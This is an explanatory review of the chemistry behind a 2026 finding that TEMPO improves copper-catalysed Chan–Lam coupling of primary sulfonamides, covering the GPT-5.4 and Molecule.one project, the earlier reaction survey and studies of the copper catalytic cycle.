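# TEMPO as an additive in the Chan–Lam coupling of primary sulfonamides: the result from GPT-5.4 and Maria

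## The reaction, the molecules and the June 2026 announcement

The Chan–Lam coupling is a reaction that uses copper to join a carbon atom to a nitrogen, oxygen or sulfur atom. The carbon comes from a boronic acid, a molecule with the group –B(OH)₂. The reaction also needs an oxidant, a substance that takes electrons away, which is usually oxygen from the air. Dominic Chan, Patrick Lam and David Evans introduced the reaction in 1998, in papers published at almost the same time. Drug chemists still use it because it works under mild conditions with cheap ingredients.

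The Chan–Lam coupling runs poorly on primary sulfonamides, a class of molecules that drug chemists would like to use in it. Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues report in *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings* that adding TEMPO, a stable compound, helps. It raised the mean yield from 16.6% to 25.2% across 96 combinations of starting materials. The idea of trying TEMPO came from GPT-5.4, a language model made by OpenAI, and an automated laboratory at the chemistry company Molecule.one tested it in 10,080 very small reactions.

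### What a carbon–nitrogen bond is worth

Most medicines taken as tablets are small carbon-based molecules, and most of those contain nitrogen. Nitrogen can form hydrogen bonds, weak attractions that help hold a drug in place on the protein it acts on. It also often determines whether the molecule carries an electric charge in the body, which affects how well it dissolves and how easily it enters cells.

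The bond between carbon and nitrogen is also a practical place to join two parts of a molecule. A chemist who can form it reliably can keep two stocks of parts and join any member of one to any member of the other. Twelve sulfonamides and eight boronic acids, the numbers in each of the 2026 screens, give 96 different products from twenty starting materials. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) points out that chemists can only test molecules that they can make or otherwise obtain. An unreliable reaction therefore removes candidates from a drug project before anyone knows whether they would have worked.

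A sulfonamide contains a sulfur atom that carries two oxygen atoms and a nitrogen atom. In a primary sulfonamide the nitrogen still has both its hydrogens, and chemists write the molecule as R–SO₂NH₂, where R stands for whatever carbon group sits on the other side of the sulfur. Sulfonamides turn up in anticancer drugs, antimicrobials and diuretics. The coupling replaces one of the two hydrogens with an aromatic ring, a flat ring of atoms such as benzene, which chemists abbreviate to Ar. The product is R–SO₂NH–Ar, an N-aryl sulfonamide. (The N says that the ring sits on the nitrogen.)

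Gandhi, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Data Science-Driven Discovery of Optimal Conditions and a Condition-Selection Model*, note that this arrangement occurs in approved drugs for several kinds of disease. They attribute its popularity to its polarity, shape and hydrogen bonding, and to the acidity of the one remaining N–H. Chemists can tune that acidity by changing the groups on either side, which changes how much of the drug carries a charge in the blood.

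### From R–SO₂NH₂ to R–SO₂NH–Ar

With oxygen from air as the oxidant, the whole change fits on one line:

R–SO₂NH₂ + Ar–B(OH)₂ + ½ O₂ → R–SO₂NH–Ar + B(OH)₃

The nitrogen loses a hydrogen and gains the ring, and the boron leaves as boric acid. In one example from the project, 4-bromo-3-fluorobenzenesulfonamide and phenylboronic acid give 4-bromo-3-fluoro-N-phenylbenzenesulfonamide. Here, an unsubstituted benzene ring has moved from boron to nitrogen.

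The reaction needs an oxidant to remove two surplus electrons. The new bond between the nitrogen and the ring holds two electrons, but the nitrogen supplies a pair and the ring supplies the pair that bonded it to boron, making four. In the better-known palladium couplings, the ring starts out attached to a halogen atom, which takes the extra pair with it when it leaves. Boron cannot do this, so another substance must take the electrons. Chemists call the substance that finally takes them the terminal oxidant.

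The copper starts as copper(II), a copper atom that has lost two electrons. The nitrogen and the ring both attach to the copper, then bond to each other and detach, and the copper ends up as copper(I), with one more electron than before. Each new bond releases two electrons, so two copper atoms must each take up one for every molecule of product. Copper(I) cannot start another coupling until the oxidant turns it back into copper(II). Rzymkowski and colleagues treat this reoxidation as a basic requirement of the reaction.

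The last ingredient is a base, potassium carbonate. The sulfonamide's nitrogen binds copper only weakly because the neighboring SO₂ group draws electrons away from it. The base removes a hydrogen ion from the sulfonamide, and the nitrogen then binds copper more readily.

Two side reactions are common. The product still has an N–H bond, so it can react again and gain a second ring, which is called diarylation. The boronic acid can also undergo oxidative deboronation before it reaches the nitrogen. In this reaction, oxidation breaks the carbon–boron bond and leaves a phenol, a ring with an –OH group where the boron was. This makes it harder to choose an oxidant, because one that renews the copper may also destroy the boronic acid.

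### TEMPO

TEMPO is short for 2,2,6,6-tetramethylpiperidinyloxyl. The molecule is a six-membered ring containing a nitrogen atom. An oxygen atom is bonded to the nitrogen, and four methyl groups (–CH₃) crowd around both. TEMPO is an orange-red solid that melts at about body temperature.

TEMPO is also a radical, meaning it has an unpaired electron. Most radicals react almost as soon as they form, often with each other. In TEMPO, the methyl groups keep other molecules at a distance and the unpaired electron is spread over the nitrogen and oxygen, so the compound is stable enough to buy, weigh out and store in a bottle. Chemists call stable N–O radicals aminoxyls.

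TEMPO is a mild oxidant, much gentler than the peroxides and persulfates used for strong oxidation. It can accept one electron together with a hydrogen ion, which turns it into a compound with an ordinary N–OH group. Copper and TEMPO together are a standard way to turn alcohols into aldehydes using air. Rzymkowski and colleagues chose to test TEMPO partly because of its known effects on copper's gain and loss of electrons, though they add that its exact role in Chan–Lam coupling remains unresolved.

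### One reaction, counted out

The best conditions from the second of the project's two screens make a good worked example because the amounts are simple. Each reaction took place in one well of a 96-well plastic plate. The supporting information for *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings* gives the recipe, with amounts in micromoles (µmol). One micromole is about 6 × 10¹⁷ molecules.

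| Ingredient | Amount | Equivalents | mol% | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary sulfonamide | 0.4 µmol | 1 | 100 | supplies the nitrogen |
| Arylboronic acid | 0.516 µmol | 1.29 | 129 | supplies the ring |
| Copper(II) acetate | 0.08 µmol | 0.2 | 20 | catalyst |
| TEMPO | 0.8 µmol | 2 | 200 | mild oxidant |
| Potassium carbonate | 0.8 µmol | 2 | 200 | base |

All of this was kept at 60 °C for 18 hours in 28.6 microlitres of liquid, roughly half a drop. The liquid was dimethylacetamide (DMA) and diglyme in a ratio of about 3 to 7. Diglyme was the solvent the team wanted to study, and the DMA was present because the starting materials were already dissolved in it.

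Equivalents and mol% both compare an ingredient with the sulfonamide, molecule for molecule, so 0.8 µmol of TEMPO to 0.4 µmol of sulfonamide is 2 equivalents, or 200 mol%. Chemists tend to use equivalents for things the reaction consumes and mol% for the catalyst. The boronic acid is in slight excess, at 1.29 equivalents, to allow for losses. This is less than the 1.5 to 3 equivalents that Rzymkowski and colleagues describe as usual.

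Yield is the share of the sulfonamide that ends up as the wanted product. The well holds 0.4 µmol of sulfonamide, so a 25% yield is 0.1 µmol of product, or about 33 micrograms of the bromo-fluoro compound above. The other 0.3 µmol of sulfonamide has either not reacted or turned into something else. Such a small amount of product in half a drop of solvent is impractical to weigh, so the screens estimated it from how strongly the product absorbed light.

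Copper is a catalyst in this reaction, which means that it takes part and is then regenerated so that it can take part again. Two copper atoms change from copper(II) to copper(I) for each molecule of product. If the copper were not regenerated, 0.08 µmol of it could make only 0.04 µmol of product, a yield of 10%. To reach 25%, each copper atom has to go through the cycle two and a half times on average. That is low for a catalyst, and it gives some idea of how sluggish the reaction is with these molecules even at its best.

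A coupling releases two electrons, and each TEMPO molecule takes up one when it turns into its N–OH form, so 2 equivalents would in principle be enough to replace oxygen completely as the oxidant. It is unclear whether TEMPO does so here, because the laboratory sealed its plates with foil in ordinary air, leaving some oxygen in every well. The "no-oxidant" controls, which the team ran without an additive for comparison, therefore also contained oxygen.

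### The announcement of 17 June 2026

OpenAI published the result on 17 June 2026, along with the preprint and a rewritten version of the model's reasoning. Work had begun with the first prompt on 4 March, and the team sent its findings to outside experts on 4 June. Four chemists from outside the project reviewed the preprint. OpenAI reports that chemists found the suggestion of TEMPO surprising. The preprint has 22 authors, 19 from Molecule.one and three from OpenAI.

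Piotr Byrski, Paweł Włodarczyk-Pruszyński and Stanisław Jastrzębski founded Molecule.one, the less familiar partner, in 2018, according to xyz.pl's *The race to build the AI scientist*, and its laboratory is in Dziekanów Leśny, near Warsaw. The company's system, Maria, named after Maria Skłodowska-Curie, combines AI software for chemistry with that laboratory and data from earlier reactions. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* gives the laboratory's capacity as 12,000 reactions a week. At that rate, the project's 10,080 reactions would take less than a week, so most of the three months must have gone on other work, such as choosing what to test, preparing materials and interpreting the results.

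Scientists at Molecule.one wrote prompts that asked GPT-5.4 whether some general strategy could improve some class of reaction, and the model generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Chemists read the highest-ranked ones and chose four for the laboratory. After the first phase, they suggested keeping the same molecules and exploring different reaction conditions, according to OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*. GPT-5.4 itself proposed the focus on primary sulfonamides and the use of mild oxidants such as TEMPO. Maria turned the plan into detailed instructions, ran the reactions and analysed them. Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, told Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, that GPT-5.4 then reanalysed the data and proposed a second round. Chemists corrected the plans, and their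 largest change was to exclude the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide, which they feared would react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison. They also helped to prepare reagents, tested the effect of TEMPO by hand on fourteen pairs of starting materials at a larger scale, and wrote the paper.

The TEMPO proposal's project name is OAI-M1-03. Of the other three proposals sent to the laboratory, OpenAI lists two as experimentally proven and one as disproved. Byrski was slightly more cautious in his interview with xyz.pl, saying that one of the four still needed a few more data points.

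OpenAI describes a larger role for people than its partner does. It calls the workflow "near-autonomous" and says that human judgment remained essential, whereas Byrski told xyz.pl that a language model and a laboratory had achieved the result "without a critical role for humans". OpenAI's wording fits the record better, because chemists picked four proposals out of thousands, and the model included TEMPO in its plans only after they had asked it to look at reaction conditions.

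## Earlier syntheses and a survey of 3,904 reactions: why primary sulfonamides couple unreliably

Chemists usually make N-aryl sulfonamides by a method that is older than the Chan–Lam coupling and needs no metal. They mix a sulfonyl chloride (R–SO₂Cl) with an aniline (Ar–NH₂), an aromatic ring that already carries a nitrogen. The nitrogen bonds to the sulfur, replacing the chlorine, and a mild base such as pyridine neutralises the acid that forms. The Chan–Lam coupling instead forms the bond between the nitrogen and the aromatic ring.

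Demand for the products is steady. The melanoma drugs vemurafenib and dabrafenib and the weedkiller sulfentrazone all contain the R–SO₂NH–Ar arrangement. New candidates keep appearing, and many are still made by the classical route. *Antimitotic Naphthalene Sulfonamides Are Potent Antitumor Agents Acting Differently from Colchicine*, published in June 2026, describes one such series. To make its first compound, the chemists stirred equal amounts of a sulfonyl chloride and an aniline at room temperature for 30 hours. The crude yield was 87%, and about half of the crude product remained after crystallisation.

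### Where the classical route fails

That aniline carried no strongly electron-withdrawing groups. Many of the rings that drug chemists want do, and they hold the nitrogen's electrons more tightly, so the aniline attacks the sulfur slowly or hardly at all. Gandhi and colleagues list this among the faults of the classical route. Another is that water attacks sulfonyl chlorides, which makes them awkward to store and to carry through a long synthesis.

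Both ingredients may also be genotoxic, meaning that they can damage DNA, so a manufacturer has to show that almost none of either remains in the finished medicine. Thieme's *Synthesis of N-Arylsulfonamides by a Copper-Catalyzed Reaction of Chloramine-T and Arylboronic Acids* describes the starting materials as often highly toxic, carcinogenic and mutagenic.

ODM-203 is an experimental antitumor drug with an N-aryl sulfonamide at one end. In the original synthesis, chemists reduced a nitro group to an aniline, protected the aniline for the next reactions, removed the protecting group, and then added the sulfonyl chloride. Gandhi and colleagues planned a route in which the ring carries boron instead, and they would couple the ring with a primary sulfonamide in the last step. A chemist could then make ten versions of the drug with different sulfonamides by repeating only that step.

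### Palladium, nickel and some newer methods

Other metals can also attach an aryl ring to a primary sulfonamide. In *A General Method for Palladium-Catalyzed Reactions of Primary Sulfonamides with Aryl Nonaflates* (2011), Shekhar, Dunn and colleagues used palladium and aryl nonaflates, which carry a fluorine-rich group that leaves easily. Aryl chlorides are cheaper and more plentiful, but for years only palladium could couple them with sulfonamides. In *Nickel‐Catalyzed Cross‐Coupling of Sulfonamides With (Hetero)aryl Chlorides* (2020), McGuire, Simon and colleagues did it with an air-stable form of a nickel catalyst.

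In July 2025, *General method for carbon–heteroatom cross-coupling reactions via semiheterogeneous red-light metallaphotocatalysis* described a red-light-driven coupling that works for eleven types of partner. Its eleven sulfonamide products formed in 43–69% yield. *Cu-catalyzed N–S bond coupling between hydroxylamines and sulfinic acids* (2026) returns to forming the nitrogen–sulfur bond, but uses neither the aniline nor the sulfonyl chloride. It also needs no added oxidant, possibly because the hydroxylamine serves as one.

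Drug chemists often use older methods. In July 2026, *Synthesis of new sulfoximines and sulfonimidamides derivatives as NKCC1 inhibitors* reported making sulfonamides with copper iodide and bromobenzene at 80 °C. Gandhi and colleagues counted fewer than 40 reports of attaching a ring directly to a primary sulfonamide by any method. Most of these reactions needed high temperatures, a lot of catalyst or both, and few of the reports included more than a handful of examples.

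The Chan–Lam coupling is attractive by comparison because it runs at mild temperatures and tolerates nitrogen-containing rings better than palladium does. It also usually leaves chlorine and bromine atoms on the ring intact, so a chemist can use them to attach other groups later.

### A weak nitrogen with two hydrogens

In most couplings of this kind, the sulfonamide nitrogen acts as a nucleophile, meaning it supplies both electrons of a new bond. The electron-withdrawing SO₂ group makes the nitrogen a poor nucleophile. Adding base helps by giving it a negative charge, but that charge spreads onto the two oxygens, so even the charged form is weakly nucleophilic.

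Sulfonamides are also weak nucleophiles with other metals. Becica, Hruszkewycz and colleagues (2019), in *High-Throughput Discovery and Evaluation of a General Catalytic Method for N-Arylation*, call them poor nucleophiles in palladium couplings and had to screen for a ligand, a molecule that binds the metal and tunes it, to overcome the problem. Manna, Pilania and colleagues (2026), in *Mild N‑Arylation of Sulfoximines With (Hetero)aryl Chlorides Enabled by α‐Methylnaphthyl‐tBuBrettPhos Palladium Triflate*, describe sulfoximines, relatives of sulfonamides in which an N–H group sits on a sulfur flanked by two carbon groups, as weak nucleophiles. Yet sulfoximines outcompeted primary sulfonamides in *Thermal Nickel-Catalyzed N‑Arylation of NH-Sulfoximines with (Hetero)aryl Chlorides Enabled by PhPAd-DalPhos Ligation*. The order may differ with copper, but the nickel result suggests that primary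 sulfonamides are even weaker nucleophiles than sulfoximines.

The second hydrogen causes a separate problem, diarylation. The first ring makes the remaining hydrogen slightly easier for a base to remove, so the product can compete with the starting material for copper and boronic acid. Each diarylated molecule uses two molecules of boronic acid and leaves one fewer molecule of the wanted product.

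Conditions that compensate for the weak nucleophilicity of sulfonamides can make diarylation worse. Vantourout, Li and colleagues, in *Mechanistic insight enables practical, scalable, room temperature Chan–Lam N-arylation of N-aryl sulfonamides*, developed a positively charged copper catalyst for sulfonamides that already have an aryl group on nitrogen. A chemist making a singly arylated product wants these molecules not to react further.

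Reaction conditions can also determine which nitrogen reacts. Zu, Liu and colleagues (2019) worked with molecules that contain both an ordinary amine and a primary sulfonamide. In *Chemoselective N-arylation of aminobenzene sulfonamides via copper catalysed Chan–Evans–Lam reactions*, they could attach the aryl ring to either nitrogen by changing the copper source, the solvent and the base. This control is useful to someone who has worked out the rules for one molecule, but conditions tuned for one sulfonamide may give quite different results with another.

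Gandhi and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the nitrogen partner's interaction with copper. Earlier mechanistic studies suggest that the nitrogen partner may bind the metal at every stage of the cycle and even help regenerate the catalyst, so changing the sulfonamide also changes the catalyst.

### Choosing 44 sulfonamides

Gandhi and colleagues searched the Chan–Lam literature and found only 19 examples of primary sulfonamides, in twelve journal articles and six patents. The patents included some complicated molecules, but the reactions often used a lot of copper, sometimes as much copper as sulfonamide.

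The published examples also resembled one another. Abigail Doyle's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran the study with chemists at the drug company Johnson & Johnson, which gave them access to the sulfonamide library of Janssen, its pharmaceutical arm. To see how well that library covered the available molecules, they compared it with 3,547 commercially available primary sulfonamides. They calculated 1,182 properties for each molecule and compressed these into a two-dimensional map on which similar molecules lie close together. Twelve of the library's sulfonamides had appeared in earlier Chan–Lam work, and all twelve fell in the same corner of the map. The map is crude, since its two axes capture only about a quarter of the variation, but the clustering helps to explain why published recipes had worked so poorly on other sulfonamides.

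For the actual selection, the team switched to properties from quantum-chemical calculations, which they expected to relate more directly to how a molecule reacts. A clustering program sorted the library into six groups. The chemists then picked representatives from each group roughly in proportion to its size, favoring molecules they could easily obtain. They chose 22 sulfonamides to learn from and another 22 to test their conclusions on. Of the test set, 17 came from the Janssen library and five from the commercial list.

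This is a better sample than chemists usually collect. They typically develop a reaction on one or two convenient molecules and then report the others that work, so readers learn little about the ones that don't.

### What the plates showed

The main screen combined two boronic acids with four copper catalysts, four solvents, and five bases or no base at all. That makes 192 combinations for each sulfonamide, and the 3,072 reactions in the grid correspond to sixteen sulfonamides. A follow-up screen of 15 more bases added 480 reactions. (The article's main text does not itemise the remaining 352.)

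The team measured yields against pure samples of the products, which is more accurate than estimating them but takes much more work. They had to make 64 samples before the screen could begin, including products with one ring and with two. They adapted the protocol of Vantourout and colleagues because it tends to give both kinds in the same flask. Many of these preparations yielded less than 20%. For three products that were especially hard to make, the chemists switched from copper back to the sulfonyl chloride route.

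About 28% of the screening reactions gave less than 10% of the wanted product, and the rest were spread across the whole range from 10% to 100%. Diarylation was less common than its reputation might suggest, with one reaction in ten giving more than 10% of the diarylated product. The grid deliberately included poor combinations, such as those without a base, so the 28% is not the failure rate of a good recipe, but it does show how much the outcome depends on the conditions.

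Most Chan–Lam recipes use organic bases such as triethylamine or pyridine, but primary sulfonamides did best with the inorganic salts potassium carbonate and potassium phosphate. The best solvent was 1,2-dichloroethane, which gave high yields with either salt for all 22 sulfonamides in the training set. In the follow-up screen, cesium fluoride and potassium tert-butoxide, a strong base, also worked broadly. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the base's metal ion may change how easily copper gains and loses electrons, but they did not test this.

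Sulfonamides with extra electron-withdrawing groups did better on average than electron-rich ones, which suggests that a shortage of electrons on the nitrogen, the usual explanation for why it is a weak nucleophile, is not the whole problem. A likely reason is that these groups also make it easier for the base to remove a hydrogen ion, which can outweigh the loss of electron density. Sulfonamides containing pyridine or pyrazole rings also did well, although such rings often bind to metal catalysts and disable them.

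### One recipe for most molecules

A drug chemist rarely needs the best possible yield. A few milligrams are usually enough for a first biological test, and making the next compound matters more than getting another 20% of this one. Gandhi and colleagues therefore describe the ideal as a single set of conditions that gives "enough" product. In drug discovery, a reaction is reliable if the same conditions give enough product for most pairs of starting materials, including pairs that nobody has tried before.

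The alternative is to optimise the conditions for every pair, which quickly becomes impractical. The survey's grid held 96 combinations of copper, solvent and base, so testing them all for each of 96 products would take 9,216 reactions, nearly as many as the whole TEMPO project.

Average yield is a poor guide to reliability in this sense. A recipe that gives 40% for every pair has the same average as one that gives 80% for half the pairs and nothing for the rest, but the second produces only half the compounds on the list.

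By this standard, some conditions in the survey were general enough to be useful. But for 16 of the 22 training sulfonamides, the best conditions were different from the most general ones. A chemist who uses the same conditions for every sulfonamide will therefore usually lose some yield, and may get no product at all from a difficult one.

### From the plate to the flask

The best conditions from the plates needed more work before they ran well at larger scale. The bases did not dissolve fully, so results depended on how well the solids mixed with the liquid. The chemists replaced air with pure oxygen. Of the two promising new bases, potassium tert-butoxide gave less diarylation than cesium fluoride, especially in ethanol. Adding ten equivalents of water raised the yield a little and made the results more repeatable.

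The final protocol uses 20 mol% copper(II) acetate, 2 equivalents of potassium tert-butoxide and 10 equivalents of water in ethanol. The reaction runs under oxygen at 60 °C, and took 18 hours in the ODM-203 example. Ethanol is an odd choice of solvent because alcohols can themselves be arylated in Chan–Lam couplings, but the chemists saw no sign of this here.

To find out why this mixture worked, they followed the boronic acid by NMR, a technique that detects changes in an atom's surroundings. Adding potassium tert-butoxide shifted the boron signal by about 25 parts per million, which fits a boron atom with four neighbors instead of the usual three. They then made this four-neighbor compound separately and used it in the reaction in place of the boronic acid. The yield was the same, which supports the idea that the compound forms during the reaction. They propose, by analogy with palladium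 chemistry, that the four-neighbor compound transfers its ring to copper more easily. Further tests with other bases and solvents suggested that the active base is ethoxide, which forms when tert-butoxide reacts with ethanol. Potassium carbonate, the base in the TEMPO recipe, did not shift the boron signal.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the protocol on their training and test sulfonamides, pairing each with 4-methoxyphenylboronic acid. They report good to high yields for nearly all, mostly with little or no diarylation. Ring groups next to the sulfonamide caused little trouble, although two very crowded molecules reacted poorly.

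The other failures mostly had recognisable causes. Four sulfonamides contained esters, which the strongly basic mixture can split. In another, a nucleophile could displace a group from the ring. Two, one of them also an ester, could react with copper at a halogen atom. For these molecules, the chemists went back to potassium carbonate in dichloroethane, which gave usable yields but up to 28% of the diarylated product. One sulfonamide gave only a trace of product under either recipe, probably because copper broke its nitrogen–oxygen bond.

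There were two recipes by the end. The stronger base is more selective, while the milder one avoids damaging fragile molecules but allows a second ring to attach more often.

The team also ran seven published protocols on two test sulfonamides, one with a carbon chain and one with an aromatic ring. The new protocol gave the highest yield for both. Several of the older protocols worked much better for one sulfonamide than for the other. The protocol of Vantourout and colleagues came closest to the new one, so the team compared the two on eleven sulfonamides in all. The new protocol gave higher yields for nine and similar yields for the other two.

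The drug candidate ODM-203 was a harder test. For the last step of its synthesis, the chemists tried their own protocol and four earlier ones, including those of Nasrollahzadeh, Ehsani and Maham (2014) in *Copper-Catalyzed N-Arylation of Sulfonamides with Boronic Acids in Water* and of Pan and colleagues (2009). The table gives the main conditions they used.

| Protocol | Copper source | mol% copper | Base | Solvent | Temperature |
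|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | copper(II) acetate | 20 | potassium tert-butoxide | ethanol with water | 60 °C |
| Vantourout and colleagues | a copper(I) salt | 50 | potassium phosphate | acetonitrile | room temperature |
| Nasrollahzadeh and colleagues | copper(II) acetate | 20 | potassium carbonate | water | boiling |
| Pan and colleagues | copper(II) acetate | 20 | potassium carbonate | isopropanol | 90 °C |
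| Zu and colleagues | copper(I) chloride | 40 | triethylamine | dioxane | room temperature |

The new protocol gave ODM-203 in 58% yield on a very small scale and 50% on a scale twenty times larger. Only one of the four older protocols worked, with a 50% yield and more diarylation. In all five, the chemists used four molecules of sulfonamide for every molecule of the boron partner, which helped by making diarylation less likely. That excess is affordable for a small, cheap sulfonamide like this one, but it would be wasteful for one that took ten steps to make.

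### Predicting conditions for a new sulfonamide

Because the best conditions differed for so many molecules, the team wanted a program that could suggest conditions for a sulfonamide that nobody had coupled before. They trained several kinds of model on the screening data, and a neural network did best. Its inputs included calculated properties of the sulfonamide, such as charges on particular atoms and how easily it loses a hydrogen ion, along with labels for the copper, base, solvent and boronic acid.

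They scored the models on ranking because a chemist choosing what to try first cares less about the exact yield. For each sulfonamide, they took the conditions the model predicted to be best or nearly best and checked where these actually ranked. A score of 100 would mean the model always picked the top conditions, and random picks should score about 50. They also trained a simpler network that received only labels and no chemical properties.

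| Test | Score with chemical properties | Score with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the data held back | 94.8 | 94.2 |
| One whole sulfonamide held back at a time | 85.1 | 83.4 |
| The 22 sulfonamides kept for testing | 75.2 | 77.3 |

The last row matters most to a chemist with a new molecule. A score of 75 is useful, and for 12 of the 22 test sulfonamides the picks ranked above the 70th percentile. The model performed worst on sulfonamides that bind copper in unusual ways and on very electron-poor ones.

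However, the labels-only network did at least as well without any information about the new molecules. It cannot distinguish between unfamiliar sulfonamides, so it can only recommend the conditions that worked best across the training set. Most of the model's success on new sulfonamides therefore seems to come from identifying conditions that work well in general. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the gain from chemical properties was marginal overall, but argue that the fuller model follows the behavior of individual molecules better.

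Some individual results support them. Two of the test sulfonamides had given 0% and 18% under the standard protocol. The chemists asked the model for alternatives, tried its suggestions and got more than 60% for both. This would be useful to a chemist whose molecule reacts poorly, but two cases are too few to show how often the model's suggestions would work.

### Two boronic acids

The survey covers sulfonamides much better than boronic acids, since its main grid used only two boronic acids. Gandhi and colleagues found that the boronic acid's electronic character had little effect on yield, but two examples cannot establish this for the thousands that a chemist can buy. Boronic acids also vary in size, in whether they contain atoms that bind copper, and in how quickly they decompose during the reaction.

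The bench work widened the range somewhat. The chemists coupled one sulfonamide with nine different boron partners, including electron-rich and electron-poor rings, two crowded ones and a pyridine. Most reacted well, but the crowded ones gave lower yields. The chemists also coupled the painkiller celecoxib, a primary sulfonamide, with six more complicated partners that chemists at Merck had assembled as a test set for new reactions, and got moderate yields.

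These experiments varied one coupling partner at a time, so they cannot show whether a boronic acid that works with an easy sulfonamide also works with a difficult one. A chemist needs to know this when combining a set of sulfonamides with a set of boronic acids. The predictive model has the same limitation because it represents the two boronic acids only as labels and cannot make predictions for a third. The 2026 screens used fewer sulfonamides but tested each with every boronic acid in the set.

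Rzymkowski and colleagues took their starting conditions from the survey, and GPT-5.4 cited it when choosing primary sulfonamides as the target, according to OpenAI's rewritten record of the model's reasoning. The survey provided little information about the choice of oxidant, because Gandhi and colleagues varied the copper, base and solvent in their main grid but ran every reaction on the plates in ordinary air.

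## Mechanistic studies: how copper is renewed, how boronic acid is lost and what TEMPO could do

Chemists have studied how copper is renewed in the Chan–Lam coupling and how the boronic acid is lost, but mostly with alcohols and ordinary amines. Applying their findings to primary sulfonamides, and then to the effect of TEMPO, takes some guesswork.

### Where the two electrons go

Splitting the overall equation into two halves makes the electrons visible. The half that forms the product is

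ArB(OH)₂ + RSO₂NH₂ + H₂O → RSO₂NHAr + B(OH)₃ + 2 H⁺ + 2 e⁻

where H⁺ is a hydrogen ion and e⁻ an electron. The other half has to take up both electrons. Oxygen can end as water or as hydrogen peroxide, while TEMPO ends in its N–OH form, which chemists write as TEMPOH:

- ½ O₂ + 2 H⁺ + 2 e⁻ → H₂O
- O₂ + 2 H⁺ + 2 e⁻ → H₂O₂
- 2 TEMPO + 2 H⁺ + 2 e⁻ → 2 TEMPOH

The last line shows why TEMPO would need 2 equivalents, the amount in the best recipe, to replace oxygen completely. This match is weak evidence that TEMPO does replace oxygen completely, because at the recipe's mean yield of 25%, forming the product would use only half an equivalent of TEMPO.

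The wells probably did not run short of oxygen either. Converting all 0.4 µmol of sulfonamide in a well takes 0.2 µmol of O₂, the amount in about 23 µL of air. That is less than the volume of the liquid, and the requirement only doubles even if the O₂ is reduced no further than peroxide. A foil-sealed well with a modest air space would hold enough, although the oxygen still has to dissolve and reach the copper.

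An experiment with sulfenamides, which resemble sulfonamides but have no oxygen atoms on the sulfur, illustrates the electron count. *A combined experimental and computational study of ligand-controlled Chan-Lam coupling of sulfenamides* reports an 87% yield with 10 mol% copper under oxygen. Without oxygen, the copper itself had to take up the electrons. Each molecule of product then needs two copper atoms, so 10 mol% copper allows a yield of at most 5%. The measured yield was 8%, and traces of air might explain the difference.

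### The cycle, step by step

In 2009, Amanda King, Thomas Brunold and Shannon Stahl established the outline of the copper cycle with a simpler reaction, joining the ring of a boronic ester, a close relative of a boronic acid, to the oxygen of methanol. *Spectroscopic studies of the Chan-Lam amination* (Vantourout, Miras and colleagues, 2017) then examined the reaction with amines. The same laboratory later studied N-aryl sulfonamides. *Mechanistic Development and Recent Applications of the Chan–Lam Amination*, a 2019 review by West, Fyfe and colleagues, compares the two studies and finds that the main steps agree.

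The cycle begins when the nitrogen binds copper(II). Copper(II) acetate starts out as pairs of copper atoms with four acetates bridging each pair, and these pairs do not react. Vantourout and colleagues watched the pairs split using EPR, a technique that detects unpaired electrons. Piperidine, an amine that binds copper strongly, split them immediately. Aniline needed more than ten times the concentration. Extra potassium acetate, which rebuilds the pairs, lowered the yield with aniline but not with piperidine. The test did not include a primary sulfonamide. Before a base removes one of its hydrogens, a sulfonamide is a poorer electron donor than aniline, so its coupling could stall as early as this step.

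Next, the ring moves from boron to copper (transmetalation). King, Brunold and Stahl found that their mixture absorbed oxygen at a rate proportional to the amount of copper but independent of the amount of oxygen. EPR showed that almost all the dissolved copper was copper(II). If reoxidation had been the slow step, more oxygen would have sped up the reaction and copper(I) would have accumulated. They concluded that transmetalation was the slow step. King, Ryland and colleagues (2012) studied this step more closely in *Kinetic and Spectroscopic Studies of Aerobic Copper(II)-Catalyzed Methoxylation of Arylboronic Esters*. They proposed that an acetate first links copper to boron, and that a methoxide ion from the methanol replaces the acetate before the ring moves.

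For amines, the evidence comes from mass spectrometry. Vantourout and colleagues detected ions whose masses fit a complex of copper, amine and boronic ester just before the ring moves from boron to copper, and others whose masses fit copper carrying the ring just afterward. An ion's mass shows which atoms it contains but not how they are arranged, so the team used calculations to work out the structures. The calculations favored a route in which one oxygen atom bridges copper and boron while the ring moves.

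West and colleagues point out that this route needs a neutral boron compound, and that a base could interfere by binding to the boron. This seems to conflict with the survey by Gandhi and colleagues, in which such a base-bound compound worked as well as the boronic acid. The conflict may not matter for the TEMPO recipe, because potassium carbonate did not form such a compound.

The copper carrying the ring then loses one more electron and becomes copper(III). In the accepted account, a second copper(II) atom takes the electron and becomes copper(I). The 2009 study supports this account, because the reaction consumed two copper(II) atoms for each boronic ester and could proceed without oxygen. Nobody has observed the copper(III) compound during a Chan–Lam amination, but chemists have made similar copper(III) compounds by holding the metal inside a large ring-shaped molecule, and those do form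 bonds to nitrogen. It is also unclear why one copper(II) atom should take an electron from another. West and colleagues reason that the two must have different groups attached, but say that chemists do not yet understand how this happens.

Once copper reaches the +3 state, the nitrogen and the ring bond to each other and leave, and the copper gains two electrons to become copper(I). Vantourout and colleagues calculated that forming a carbon–nitrogen bond at this point is favored over forming a carbon–oxygen bond by 36.9 kilocalories per mole. This is a very large margin, since a difference of one kilocalorie per mole changes a rate about fivefold at room temperature. They inferred that the phenol by-product does not come from this copper(III) compound.

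Both copper atoms are now copper(I), and the oxidant has to return them to copper(II). Vantourout and colleagues stirred copper(I) acetate in acetonitrile under air and followed its color by spectroscopy. The copper(I) did not oxidize on its own or with triethylamine, a base. It oxidized quickly with acetic acid and at an intermediate rate with both acid and base. Oxidation was also somewhat faster with piperidine than with aniline, which suggests that the nitrogen partner helps by binding to copper(I).

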